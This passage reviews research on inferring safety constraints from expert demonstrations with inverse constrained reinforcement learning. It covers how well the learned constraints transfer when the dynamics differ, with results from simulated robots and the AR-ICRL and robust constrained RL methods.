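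They tested this version on four simulated systems, learning the dynamics from a single expert trajectory in each. The learned boundary was exact for the quadcopter. For Half Cheetah it was −2.98 instead of −3, and for a swimming robot 0.048 instead of 0.04. For Ant it was −2.05 instead of −3, which forbids almost one unit of safe track. They link this larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. These tests concern errors in modelling one environment and don't cover transfer to another.

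The neural-network version may also assign cost to earlier, harmless states that led to a violation only under the source dynamics. For each higher-reward alternative to the expert's behaviour, it raises the average cost across all 24 predicted steps, including those before any violation. In Half Cheetah, none of these alternatives violated the constraint on the first step, but 83% violated it on the last. The paper did not test whether assigning cost to earlier states affected transfer.

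Another approach is to prepare for a range of dynamics from the start. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) showed that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its algorithm, AR-ICRL, adjusts the constraint so that policies trained to be robust match the expert's demonstrations. Xu and Liu reported that it worked in discrete and continuous environments. Yue and colleagues note that the method covers only a limited range of dynamics chosen in advance, and they regard transfer to new environments as largely unexplored.

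Once the constraint is known, a policy that is safe in training may still break it in the real environment. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) look for a policy that remains safe across a set of possible dynamics. A learner could apply this method to an inferred cost. In Yue and colleagues' soft-constraint example, a learner that allows for any success rate between 90% and 100% gets a worst-case inferred cost of 0.85, which exceeds the budget, so it goes around. If it considers only rates between 85% and 93%, its worst-case inferred cost is about 0.79, and it takes the direct route even though the true cost is above the budget throughout that range.
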